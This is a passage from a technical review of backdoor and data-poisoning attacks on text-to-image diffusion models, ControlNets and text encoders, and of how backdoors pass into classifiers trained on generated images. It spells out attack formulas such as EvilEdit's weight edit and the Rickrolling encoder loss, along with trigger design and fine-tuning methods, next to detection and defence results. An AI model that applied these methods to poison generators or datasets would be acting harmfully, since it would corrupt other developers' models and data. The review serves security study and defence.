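| Data and trigger | p_t in training | Trigger, wrong subject | Trigger, right subject | Normal image | All images with trigger |
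|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 49.6% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 26.1% | 73.4% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 49.6% | 52.1% | 7.8% | 39.4% | 59.9% |
| Caltech15, square | 60.0% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 2.5% | 94.0% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 60.0% | 52.8% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 73.4% |

The few remaining images showed the wrong subject without a trigger.

The wrong subjects are roughly what we would expect from the training loss. When Pan and colleagues changed the captions on ImageNette without adding a trigger, 51.8 per cent of the images generated for "garbage truck" showed something else, close to the 49.6 per cent in the training data. The triggers on images that did show trucks are more surprising, since the training set contained no such images. The network had learned the trigger as a separate feature of the caption and combined it with the truck.

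Other captions seemed unaffected. With non-target captions, the poisoned ImageNette models had FIDs of 22.88 and 22.94, against 22.91 for a clean one.

An attacker who also controls the loss does better, though not by a wide margin. On 500 pictures of cats and dogs with 10 per cent poisoned, the image-only attack put its mark on 24.8 per cent of the generated images. BadT2I, an attack that changes the loss and adds a trigger to the prompt, reached 38.4 per cent. With half the pictures poisoned, the rates were 76.0 and 87.6 per cent.

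### Why the trigger becomes more common

Pan and colleagues call the rise in triggered images "trigger amplification". In their experiment, 73.4 per cent of generated trucks had a trigger. Comparing this with the 10 per cent poisoning rate exaggerates the rise, because 49.6 per cent of the truck captions in the training set were already on poisoned images, and that is the fair baseline.

Most of that increase seems to come from guidance. The main experiments used a guidance weight of 5. At weights of 1, 2, 5 and 10, the share of triggered images was 54.6, 65.4, 73.4 and 77.7 per cent respectively. If the weight follows Stable Diffusion's usual convention, 1 means no guidance, and the share at that weight is only five points above the share in the training data. Pan and colleagues note that guidance affects the output less than the poisoning rate does. This is true of the total share of triggered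 images, even if guidance causes most of the increase over the training data.

Guidance strengthens the features that distinguish a caption's images from others. Here those features are the truck's shape and the trigger, so guidance favours images that have both. The measurements are consistent with this explanation. As the guidance weight rose from 1 to 10, triggered images of trucks rose from 5.6 to 22.6 per cent of the output, while triggered images of other things rose only from 49.0 to 55.1 per cent.

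The sampler also affects how often the trigger appears in generated images. On CIFAR-10, when half of the images captioned "deer" were poisoned, the trigger appeared in 88.4 per cent of generated images with the standard sampler and 63.5 per cent with a more random one. Pan and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness makes the pattern harder to copy.

Most triggered images show the right subject at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, but most show the wrong one at 10 per cent. The change looks gradual, although Pan and colleagues call it a phase transition and place it at about 5 per cent. On ImageNette with the square trigger, images of real trucks made up 33 per cent of the triggered output at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent and 26 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent. On Caltech15 the figures were 42 and 26 per cent. Results at four poisoning rates cannot establish a sharp threshold.

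Amplification also occurred with clean-label poisoning. When 5 per cent of ImageNette was poisoned, or about half of one class, 82 per cent of the images generated for that class had the trigger, and none showed the wrong subject. Pan and colleagues consider this too weak to count as poisoning in the classical sense, because the images still match the prompt.

Not every pattern is amplified. Lu and colleagues report that when only half of the target class was poisoned, their generator reproduced triggers less consistently, and a striped trigger's success rate against downstream classifiers fell from 99.6 to 76.3 per cent. With directly poisoned data, it fell only from 96.8 to 91.4 per cent. Their guidance weight of 1.8 may be part of the reason. A trigger made of fine detail had a success rate of only 2.5 per cent after plain fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion.

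### A weaker result with freer captions

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge to these findings in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark that reran nine attacks on diffusion models. They replaced the short class captions with more complex descriptions from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 850 poisoned images. The attack put its patch on 34.1 per cent of the images, as judged by GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about pictures. The version of BadT2I that inserts a patch scored 99.6 per cent with 500 poisoned images. Lin, Zhou and colleagues suggest that poisoning a small part of the data works less well when captions vary as they do in practice.

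That may be right, but their rerun also damaged the generator as a whole. Its FID was 105.2, and its images from clean prompts passed only 19.5 per cent of the content checks. The figures for BadT2I were 21.3 and 84.5 per cent. Pan and colleagues' generators did not show this damage, so the low success rate could be due to a fine-tuning run that went wrong.

Pan and colleagues had run a smaller test on 500 LAION images. They rewrote the captions of the poisoned images to make a dog the subject, and 72 to 76 per cent of the dog pictures the model then generated had the trigger. They do not report how many genuine dog captions the set contained, so the test shows that the attack can work on data that isn't sorted into neat classes, but it cannot show amplification. No other independent rerun from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, so the question remains open.

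### Poisoned duplicates and memorisation

A picture that appears five times in a training set has five times the weight in the average that the network learns. Duplicates therefore make the generator more likely to memorise a training image, or reproduce it almost exactly. Pan and colleagues put the trigger on duplicated images and compared the generator with one trained on randomly chosen poisoned images.

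The researchers used a copy-detection network to score how closely each generated image matched its nearest training image, where identical images score 1. Among the 200 closest matches on ImageNette, scores rose from below 0.3 with random poisoning to well above 0.3 with poisoned duplicates. Pairs that scored 0.3 already looked strikingly alike. The researchers also trained on the same images with and without the trigger. Three example pairs scored 0.54, 0.53 and 0.49 with the trigger and 0.31, 0.31 and 0.42 without it, but three examples are weak evidence.

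Poisoning duplicates also strengthened the attack. On ImageNette, the share of generated images with the trigger rose from 50.2 to 56.1 per cent at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, and from 73.4 to 74.2 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent. On Caltech15, it rose from 90.4 to 94.3 per cent at the lower rate and from 94.0 to 99.0 per cent at the higher. Except for ImageNette at the higher rate, these increases are larger than chance would explain in samples of 1,000, though results may also vary between training runs. Removing duplicates before training should therefore reduce copying and weaken the attack, but most of the attack's effect would remain.

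### Generated images as evidence of poisoning

Because the generator copies triggers, a developer can use its images to help detect poisoning. Pan and colleagues applied three existing detectors of poisoned images to the training set and to images from the generator trained on it. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

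Detectors scored higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, which covered three data sets, two triggers and three poisoning rates. The gains ranged from 0.001 to 0.252. On ImageNette with the Hello Kitty trigger and 5 per cent of the images poisoned, the detector STRIP improved from 0.873 to 0.990. STRIP blends other pictures into an image and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger determines it. Some results remained poor, such as those of the detector Cognitive Distillation, which improved only from 0.592 to 0.660 on Caltech15 with the same trigger and 10 per cent of the images poisoned.

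Pan and colleagues attribute the gains to the larger number of triggered images, but the triggers in generated images must also be easier to recognise individually. The larger number cannot fully explain the gains, because AUROC does not depend on how common the poisoned images are, and the detectors relied on a classifier trained on the poisoned originals. Cognitive Distillation identifies the smallest part of an image needed for the classifier's prediction, and that part was smaller in the generated images.

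The method suits a developer who has the suspect training set and the computing power to train a diffusion model on it, which took about 24 hours on four GPUs in these experiments. A positive result indicates that the set contains poison and which class the poison targets, but the developer still has to find the poisoned images in the set.

### When a classifier trained on the output is safer

Pan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the generated images instead of the poisoned originals, using equal numbers of each. Besides the square and Hello Kitty triggers, they tried WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture. The first figure in each pair is the attack success rate after training on the originals, and the second is the rate after training on generated images, with a standard classifier named ResNet-50. The column headings give the poisoning rate of the original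 set:

| Data and trigger | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87.7 → 0.9% | 98.6 → 14.7% | 99.7 → 52.5% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 67.5 → 0.9% | 88.4 → 8.0% | 97.2 → 10.8% |
| ImageNette, warping | 97.2 → 1.6% | 99.3 → 1.9% | 99.7 → 3.2% |
| Caltech15, square | 96.1 → 1.5% | 98.7 → 8.3% | 99.9 → 10.4% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 81.4 → 42.3% | 91.8 → 42.7% | 95.5 → 65.8% |
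| Caltech15, warping | 91.0 → 30.5% | 98.6 → 35.2% | 99.8 → 51.6% |

Pan and colleagues stress that the attack's success rate falls below 2 per cent when 1 per cent of the originals are poisoned, but this holds for all three triggers only on ImageNette. On Caltech15 it holds for one of the three. The protection also weakens at higher poisoning rates. The attack still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against two other classifiers, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, trained on images generated after 5 per cent of the ImageNette originals were poisoned with the square trigger.

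Their explanation is that at low poisoning rates the generator mostly puts the trigger on pictures that match their labels. This in effect turns mislabelled images into correctly labelled ones, so a classifier can learn to recognise a garbage truck without relying on the trigger. The benefit lasts only while the trigger is a weak clue to the label. Lu and colleagues built their attack from correctly labelled images with a trigger, so correct labels alone do not make the generated images safe.

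The exchange also lowers clean accuracy. ResNet-50 lost 2 to 8 percentage points on ImageNette and 9 to 11 on Caltech15. The comparison does not include a clean generator, so some of the loss may come from training on synthetic images of any kind. The exchange benefits only someone who would otherwise train on the poisoned originals. A user who adds images from a generator trained on poisoned images to a set of clean photographs takes on a new risk.

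A poisoned diffusion model can also serve as a classifier. The user adds noise to a picture, uses the score network to estimate that noise under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. On CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent of the training images poisoned, the square trigger fooled this kind of classifier 62.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.4 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18. With 5 per cent poisoned, it fooled the diffusion classifier almost as often as the ResNet-18, 97.0 per cent of the time compared with 100 per cent.

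Ignoring the largest errors restored much of the resistance to the attack. The network has learned to associate the trigger only with the target label, so under the correct label its errors concentrate where the trigger is. Dropping the top 10 per cent of error values lowered the attack's success rate to 13.6 per cent at the lower poisoning rate and 39.0 per cent at the higher one. Accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points in each case.

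## Can prompts and control images carry a backdoor?

A text-to-image model consists of several trained parts, and users can download or replace some of them separately. One is the text encoder, and another is an add-on called a ControlNet, which can supply a layout taken from another picture. An attacker who tampers with either one can leave the score network untouched. The trigger is then part of a prompt or a control image instead of the starting noise. (The PCDM attack by Sun and colleagues uses yet another conditioning input, a vector of noise.)

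People who generate training data usually type plain prompts and work from ordinary photographs. A backdoor that needs an odd character or a special logo may therefore never activate, even if it works reliably in experiments.

### How a prompt reaches the score network

Stable Diffusion's text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into vectors e_1 to e_n. Each cross-attention layer in the score network multiplies every vector by two weight matrices to get a key and a value:

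k_j = W_K·e_j and v_j = W_V·e_j

For each region i of the image, the layer computes a query q_i from the features there, and then averages the values:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij·v_j, with a_ij ∝ exp(q_i·k_j/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the weights a_ij add up to 1 for each region. W_K helps determine which regions a word affects, and W_V determines what the word contributes there.

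If an altered encoder maps the prompt "a dog" to the vectors for "a cat", an intact score network generates a normal image of a cat. Editing W_K and W_V can have the same effect with an intact encoder. Those matrices are stored in the score network's file, so comparing that file with a trusted copy would reveal the edit but not a tampered encoder.

A ControlNet makes a generated picture follow the layout of a photograph. The user runs the photograph through an extractor that keeps only its outlines, its depth or the pose of the people in it. The ControlNet converts this control map into corrections to the score network's calculations. The score network's weights stay frozen, so a ControlNet takes little compute to train and is easy to share as a separate file.

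### Backdoors that need a special prompt

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, an attack that uses pairs of text and images to plant a backdoor in a model. Its three versions add a patch to the generated image, replace one object with another, or add a style. The attacker fine-tunes the score network to produce the altered image when a prompt contains the trigger, while a frozen copy of the original model supplies the correct noise estimates for ordinary prompts. The text encoder does not change. The trigger can be a zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen.

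BadT2I's success rate depends on the version of the attack and on the model. In Lin, Zhou and colleagues' rerun, the patch appeared 99.6 per cent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 67.7 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.0. The version that replaces an object succeeded only 40.3 per cent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. AlphaNeural, a third-party website, reproduces the rerun's results.

BadT2I's poisoned pairs would stand out to anyone who inspected the data set, because the captions do not match the pictures. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from 2026, makes this objection to existing attacks and proposes one whose captions do match the pictures. The objection matters less when the attacker uploads only the finished model.

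Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) tampered with the text encoder alone in *Rickrolling the Artist*. They trained a copy of the encoder, E', to agree with the original, E, on ordinary prompts y, and to treat any prompt with the trigger as if it were the attacker's own prompt y*:

L = D(E'(y), E(y)) + β·D(E'(y + trigger), E(y*))

D measures how far apart two encodings are, and β balances the two aims. The trigger can be a single character, such as an emoji or a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". Training takes less than two minutes and uses no images, because the attacker only has to match one set of text vectors to another.

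In the results on AlphaNeural, this attack produced the attacker's content 96.8 per cent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 83.7 per cent on version 2.0. The rest of the user's request was preserved in only 5.5 and 8.5 per cent of cases respectively, as expected when the attack replaces the whole prompt. BadT2I's patch left the rest of the request intact 89.7 per cent of the time on version 1.5, so it would be harder to notice in a data set.

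EvilEdit, a 2024 attack, changes the cross-attention weights directly, without any training. Let u be the text vector for the trigger and v the vector for the attacker's target. For each key or value matrix W, the attacker looks for a new matrix W' that treats u as the old one treated v, but otherwise stays close to the old one:

minimise ‖W'·u − W·v‖² + λ‖W' − W‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives the answer in one step:

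W' = W + W·(v − u)·uᵀ / (‖u‖² + λ)

This calculation is small, and its inventors report that it takes under a second. The key and value matrices hold about 2.2 per cent of the score network's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The formula also shows how such an edit can affect other words. For a word with vector q, the layer's output moves by W·(v − u) times uᵀq / (‖u‖² + λ). If the word's vector is at right angles to the trigger's, its output does not change. If the overlap uᵀq is 30 per cent of ‖u‖², its output shifts 30 per cent as much as the trigger's. EvilEdit therefore adds a list of protected words whose outputs must stay the same, but an attacker cannot list every word a user might type.

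Some evidence suggests that tampered text encoders have a similar problem. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, a 2026 paper, measured how sensitive an encoder's output is to small changes in its input. It found that a backdoor distorts the meanings of many concepts close to the attacker's target, even without the trigger. Tests that only count successful triggers and score general image quality would miss this distortion. In a generated training set, pictures of some classes could therefore be slightly wrong even if every prompt is clean.

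### Poisoning an ordinary word

An attacker can also use common words as the trigger. In *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, a 2025 conference paper, Naseh, Roh and colleagues tied a visual bias to combinations of everyday words, so people can set it off without knowing about the attack. The resulting pictures still match their prompts, so a filter that compares the two would be unlikely to reject them.

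Nightshade corrupts a concept outright. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024) designed it partly as a defence for artists, who could use it to make pictures harmful to any developer that collected them without permission. To turn "car" into "cow", the attacker starts with photographs of cars and changes their pixels slightly:

minimise ‖F(x_car + δ) − F(x_cow)‖², with a limit on how visible δ may be

The encoder F compresses a picture into a code, and the score network learns from that code. The poisoned picture looks like a car and has a correct caption, but its code is close to that of a cow. A developer who checks pictures against captions by eye would find nothing wrong.

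Shan and colleagues report that 50 such images were very likely to corrupt "car" in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model in the same family. The corrupted model generated a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. They say so few images can be enough partly because even large collections contain few pictures of any one concept. The images are also more effective than random mislabelled ones because they all push the network towards the same kind of cow.

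A generator corrupted in this way produces bad data without a trigger. A request for 1,000 cars would produce images of cows labelled "car". This is a serious fault in a training set, but also one of the easiest to find, because a quick look at the images or a check with an independent classifier would reveal it.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, went further and used no trigger word. They edited a logo into training pictures where it looked natural, such as on a mug or a shirt, and left it out of the captions. A model fine-tuned on these pictures reproduced the logo in new ones without being prompted to. They tested eight logos the model had not seen before and six real ones, using both a large collection of high-quality images and a small set meant to teach the model a style.

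The attack relies on repeating a logo in training pictures with many different captions, so that the model learns it as part of what a typical picture looks like. Guidance probably does little to amplify the logo, because a logo that is equally common under every caption contributes about the same to the estimates with and without a prompt. In contrast, the trigger in Pan, Yao and colleagues' garbage truck pictures was largely confined to one caption.

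### A backdoor in the control branch

Lapid and Dubin (2025) tested what happens when someone poisons a ControlNet. They describe the combined noise estimate as a sum of the frozen score network and a trained branch:

ε̂(x_t, t, c) = ε_θ(x_t, t) + ε_φ(x_t, t, c)

The prompt is left out for simplicity. In an actual ControlNet, the branch adds its corrections to the score network's internal features rather than to its final estimate, but the attacker still trains only φ, the weights of the branch.

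For each poisoned example, Lapid and Dubin put a small logo on a photograph and extracted the control map again, so that the map included the logo's outline. They then paired that map with a fixed sexually explicit picture. The logo covered about a tenth of the photograph, in the lower right corner, according to Papernotes' *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*, a summary of the paper's later version. They used the ordinary training loss. If the backdoor worked, a control map containing the logo would make the model produce the explicit picture whatever the prompt.

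Each data set had 1,000 training images and 100 test images. One came from ImageNet and the other from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. An output counted as a success if a classifier gave it a score above 0.7 for explicit content and its similarity to the attacker's picture was also above 0.7. These are the success rates that Papernotes gives for the later version:

| Data and model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
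|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion XL | 8% | 61% | 78% |
| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |
| CelebA-HQ, Stable Diffusion XL | 11% | 100% | 84% |

The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned images in the set used to fine-tune the ControlNet, so 1 per cent is only ten pictures. The success rate of 90 to 98 per cent that the paper's abstract gives for this amount holds for only three of the six combinations. In the other three the rate was 64 per cent or lower, and ten pictures had almost no effect on Stable Diffusion XL, the largest of the models.

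Raising the poisoning rate did not always make the attack more successful. With Stable Diffusion 2 on faces, success fell from 98 to 74 per cent when the poisoning rate rose from 1 to 5 per cent. A sample of 100 test images would rarely produce a gap that large by chance. Papernotes attributes such falls to overfitting. Differences in training time could also explain them, because training ended early if the attack reached 100 per cent success on a validation set. Repeated runs with different random seeds would help to separate these explanations from ordinary variation between runs.

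The same method worked with body poses in place of outlines. The trigger was the silhouette of a person lying down. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time with 1 per cent of the images poisoned, 99 per cent with 5 per cent poisoned, and 74 per cent with 10 per cent poisoned.

A user can turn a ControlNet's influence up or down with a control weight, and the backdoor was practically silent below a weight of about 0.4. Above 0.5 it fired almost every time on ImageNet, and on faces with Stable Diffusion 1.5. With Stable Diffusion 2 on faces, the average score for explicit content rose more gradually and reached only about 0.65 at full weight. The additive formula suggests why there is a threshold. During training, the branch learns to supply the difference between the estimate that leads to the attacker's picture, ε_mal, and the frozen network's own estimate. If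 the user multiplies the branch by a weight λ, the sum becomes

ε̂ = (1−λ)·ε_θ + λ·ε_mal

At λ = 0.3, the frozen network still has 70 per cent of the influence, and denoising tends to produce an ordinary picture. Common software sets the weight to 1 by default, so most users would be well above the threshold. Reducing the weight is also a poor defence, because it weakens the control over layout that people use a ControlNet for.

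Success also rose with the strength of the logo, levelling off once it was blended in at about 0.4 of full strength. The logo was almost invisible up to 0.3 and increasingly noticeable beyond 0.5, so the attacker has a narrow range in which the trigger is both faint and reliable. Changing the number of denoising steps made little difference.

### Two versions of the ControlNet paper

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 and called defences against such backdoors an open problem. It also called a poisoned ControlNet "an undetectable threat", but its evidence was that the model produced pictures of normal quality from clean inputs. That rules out detecting the backdoor by quality scores, but not necessarily by inspecting the weights.

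The later version, for a 2026 conference, added a defence. The user keeps the score network frozen and fine-tunes the ControlNet at a low learning rate on images known to be clean. This cut the attack's success rate from 96 to 25 per cent on faces, but only from 100 to 93 per cent on ImageNet. According to Papernotes, faces are alike enough to push the weights in a similar direction and overwrite the backdoor, while ImageNet's mixed subjects are not. The defence is therefore unreliable for users whose own data are varied.

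The later version also puts more emphasis on synthetic data, arguing that a poisoned ControlNet would silently pass harmful content into data sets built with it. Neither version reports training a downstream model on the generated pictures, so this claim is a plausible extension of the results that still needs testing. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) addresses the spread to downstream models more directly, with an infected text-to-image generator.

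The choice of target also makes this backdoor unlikely to spread far. Many users already filter out explicit pictures, and hundreds of near-copies of one would stand out in any collection. A backdoor that changed a small detail might escape notice, but the success rates for one fixed picture don't show how reliably a ControlNet would learn to make such a change.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked this part of the system before Lapid and Dubin did. Their paper, *Control ControlNet*, proposed a backdoor for Stable Diffusion that works through a ControlNet.

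### Which of these would ordinary use set off?

The attacks differ most in what the user has to do before anything goes wrong:

| Attack | What sets it off | Would ordinary use do so? |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | A hidden character in the prompt | No, unless the user copies text that contains it |
| Altered text encoder | An emoji or look-alike letter | Not fully, though ordinary prompts may shift in meaning |
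| EvilEdit | A word or phrase that the attacker chose | Only if the user types it |
| Bias backdoor of Naseh and colleagues | A combination of common words | Yes, whenever a prompt contains them |
| Nightshade | The name of the poisoned concept | Yes |
| Silent Branding | Nothing in the prompt | Yes |
| Poisoned ControlNet | A logo or silhouette in the control image | Only if the user's pictures contain it |

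The class-name templates used to generate training data contain no emoji or invisible characters, and a user who takes prompts from elsewhere can strip such characters out automatically. BadT2I and the altered encoder, as demonstrated, are therefore a small risk to synthetic data sets. EvilEdit would be a larger risk if its trigger were a class name, but it would then corrupt every picture of the class and be as likely to be discovered as Nightshade.

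A trigger is harder to rule out in a control image than in a prompt. People often take control images from the web, and photographers' and agencies' watermarks tend to sit in a corner of the picture, much like Lapid and Dubin's logo. If an attacker chose a common watermark as the trigger, users could set off the backdoor without further help from the attacker. The published tests do not cover this case, and the attack would work only if the extractor could detect the watermark's outline.

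Poisoning that activates in ordinary use is enough to taint a data set, but a classifier trained on that data does not necessarily acquire a backdoor. Nightshade produces images of cows labeled as cars, which lower the classifier's accuracy on cars without any trigger at test time. A Silent Branding logo that appears equally often in every class does not help predict the label, so training should not teach the classifier to rely on it. The logo helps only if it is concentrated in one class, as the trigger is in the attack by Lu and colleagues.

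## Do classifiers inherit a backdoor from synthetic images?

A classifier can pick up a backdoor from generated images if they show the trigger clearly enough and the trigger helps to predict the label. Since December 2025, researchers have tested this by training classifiers on the output of tampered diffusion models. Most of the classifiers inherited the backdoor, but the attack success rate ranged from a few per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the trigger pattern, the labels and how the attacker had tampered with the generator.

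### An early attack through a GAN

In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in the weights of a GAN that makes new training images from real ones and keeps the original labels. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to turn some pictures of a 1 into a 0 with a trigger on it. The classifier's training data therefore included zeros that carried the trigger but were labelled 1.

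When the GAN did this to half of the 1s, the classifier gave the attacker's answer on 99.65 per cent of triggered digits. Its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.25 to 83.30 per cent. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the same setting cut clean accuracy from 84.14 to 29.66 per cent. Anyone who compared classifiers trained with and without this generator would have stopped using it. The attack produces mislabelled images, such as a zero labelled 1, though Rance and colleagues call it clean-label because nobody edits the labels.

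The GAN attack used a generative data pipeline to spread a backdoor three years before the Data-Chain Backdoor, which Lu and colleagues describe as the first attack to do so. Their narrower claim, that it is the first such attack on augmentation with diffusion models, is easier to defend. Their attack also avoids the two weaknesses that would have exposed the GAN, since its images match their labels and clean accuracy hardly changes.

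### The Data-Chain Backdoor

The Data-Chain Backdoor ties an image trigger to one target class and leaves every label correct. The attacker trains the generator with the ordinary noising process and loss, and the victim trains a classifier on equal numbers of generated and real images.

Lu and colleagues first trained a generator on CIFAR-10 from scratch. For comparison, they trained other classifiers directly on poisoned photographs. Both groups of classifiers had training sets with the same poisoning rate, which was 5 per cent when every target-class image in the generator's training set had the trigger and 2.5 per cent when half did.

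They borrowed four triggers from earlier work and adapted one:

- SIG adds faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave.
- LC, short for "label-consistent", distorts pictures of the target class to make them harder to recognise, then adds a mark.
- Narcissus is a fine pattern that the attacker computes with the help of a substitute classifier.
- COMBAT uses a trained network to compute a different fine pattern for each picture.
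- U-COMBAT is a universal variant of COMBAT by Lu and colleagues.

These are the attack success rates on real test photographs with the trigger added:

| Trigger | 5%, direct | 5%, through generator | 2.5%, direct | 2.5%, through generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
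| U-COMBAT | 97.7% | 79.8% | 93.3% | 65.2% |

At the higher rate, the two simple triggers, SIG and LC, worked slightly better through the generator than by direct poisoning, while Narcissus lost more than a third of its success. The comparison slightly favours the generator, because a poisoning rate of 5 per cent means 2,500 poisoned images in the original CIFAR-10 training set but 5,000 in a mixed set twice the size. This may help to explain the small gains for SIG and LC.

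Halving the poisoned share of the target class weakened every trigger more when the classifier trained on the generator's images than when it was poisoned directly, because the generator reproduced triggers less consistently. The simple triggers weakened most, with SIG falling by 23 points and LC by 58, while Narcissus fell by only 5. One likely reason is that the attacker computes Narcissus and COMBAT to push a classifier towards the target class, so the classifier needs fewer examples to learn them. A classifier associates stripes with the target class only after it has seen enough striped images in that class.

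Because of this property, a Narcissus or COMBAT pattern may fool some classifiers that were never trained on it. The CIFAR-10 results do not include a success rate against a classifier trained with images from a clean generator, so part of the 63.3 per cent for Narcissus may not be due to inheritance. The result for SIG is stronger evidence of inheritance, because plain stripes are unlikely to fool a clean classifier so reliably.

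Someone using the poisoned generator would have had little reason to suspect it. With every target-class image poisoned, the classifiers' clean accuracy was between 94.2 and 94.4 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent with a clean generator and 93.8 per cent with real images alone. The user would therefore still have seen a benefit from the synthetic data. FID was also similar, at 9.03 for the clean generator and between 8.99 and 9.47 for the poisoned ones.

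A second quality measure, the Inception Score, changed much more, rising from 10.03 for the clean generator to 16.01 for the one with SIG. The score is higher when a recognition network confidently assigns the images to a wide range of categories, and a higher score normally means better images. Lu and colleagues describe both measures as close to those of the clean model, but this Inception Score is not. A user who has only the poisoned model has no clean score to compare, though, and an unusually good result would probably not cause alarm.

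The gap between simple and fine patterns also appeared on larger images. Lu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 200 ImageNet classes at 256 by 256 pixels and used ten of the classes to train classifiers. SIG succeeded 66.8 per cent of the time through the generator and 75.6 per cent of the time by direct poisoning. U-COMBAT succeeded 51.6 and 74.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

### Why fine patterns fade

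Part of the explanation lies in the training loss. Suppose the score network estimates the clean picture correctly but leaves out the trigger pattern δ. Its noise estimate is then wrong by √ᾱ_t·δ/√(1−ᾱ_t), which adds this much to the squared error:

(ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t))·‖δ‖²

The error from leaving out a pattern therefore grows with the square of the pattern's strength. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, SIG's stripes have an amplitude of 40, so their average squared value is 40²/2, or 800. Narcissus can change any value by at most 16, so its average squared value is at most 256. COMBAT's limit is 10, which gives at most 100. Learning SIG's pattern thus reduces the network's error at least three times as much as learning Narcissus's, and at least eight times as much as learning COMBAT's. At a step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, leaving out COMBAT's pattern adds an error of at most 0.2 per cent of the noise's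 variance.

Leaving out the pattern increases the training loss most at the nearly clean steps, but there the pattern is already visible through the noise in the training image, and the network only has to preserve it. To create the pattern from pure noise, the network must learn it at the noisier steps, where leaving it out increases the loss least.

Another problem with COMBAT is that its pattern changes from picture to picture. At the noisy steps, the network's estimate is an average over many pictures, so patterns that vary tend to cancel out. U-COMBAT, which avoids some of this variation, did nearly 5 points better than COMBAT after passing through the generator at the higher poisoning rate.

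These experiments cannot separate the effect of a pattern's fineness from that of its strength, because the stripes were both coarser and stronger than the computed patterns. Strength alone does not explain the results, though, since Narcissus has a higher strength limit than COMBAT but lost more of its success.

Compression can erase even more detail. The CIFAR-10 generator worked directly on pixels, but the ImageNet generator and Stable Diffusion work on compressed codes. Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces the 192 colour values in each block of 8 by 8 pixels to about four numbers. The decoder then fills in plausible texture and may not restore a small change that varies from one pixel to the next. SIG's six stripes are about 43 pixels apart in a picture 256 pixels wide, so each one covers several blocks and is more likely to survive.

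Lu and colleagues also report that the trigger is easier to see partway through sampling than in the finished image. They suggest that the network builds coarse structures first and later blends the trigger in to make the picture look natural. The coarse structures coming first is plausible, but the blending is less so, because the training images show the trigger at full strength and the loss does not reward the network for making it less visible.

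Guidance could also produce this effect. At the noisiest steps, the estimate for the target class contains the full pattern, while the estimate without a label averages over ten classes and contains about a tenth of it. With the study's guidance weight of 1.8, Ho and Salimans's formula gives a combined estimate containing the pattern at 2.8·1 − 1.8·0.1, or about 2.6, times its full strength. Once the pattern is visible in the noisy image, the estimate without a label includes it too, and the exaggeration shrinks.

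### Why simple fine-tuning fails

Training the ImageNet model from scratch took 393 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten classes took about one, on a less powerful GPU. An attacker would therefore probably prefer to fine-tune, but the simplest fine-tuning method hardly worked.

Lu and colleagues chose golf balls as the target class and COMBAT as the trigger. After plain fine-tuning on golf ball pictures containing the trigger, the attack succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model's FID was 79.21, against 23.07 for a model fine-tuned on clean images of all ten classes. The trigger had spread to images of other classes, so, like a Silent Branding logo, it no longer helped to predict the label. Pan, Yao and colleagues did not have this problem when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, probably because their training sets included clean pictures of all the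 other classes.

The full method has three additions. One preserves the model's normal output for the other classes, another pushes the generated golf balls further from everything else, and the third prepares the trigger so that more of it survives compression. Together they raised the success rate to 46.5 per cent and brought FID down to 24.84. The researchers then removed one addition at a time:

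| Fine-tuning method | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.5% | 79.21 |
| Full method | 46.5% | 24.84 |
| Without protection for other classes | 0.2% | 73.53 |
| Without trigger preparation | 26.4% | 25.55 |
| Without separation of golf balls | 38.7% | 24.88 |

Confining the trigger to one class therefore mattered most. SIG again did better than the fine pattern, with a success rate of 63.7 per cent and an FID of 25.23.

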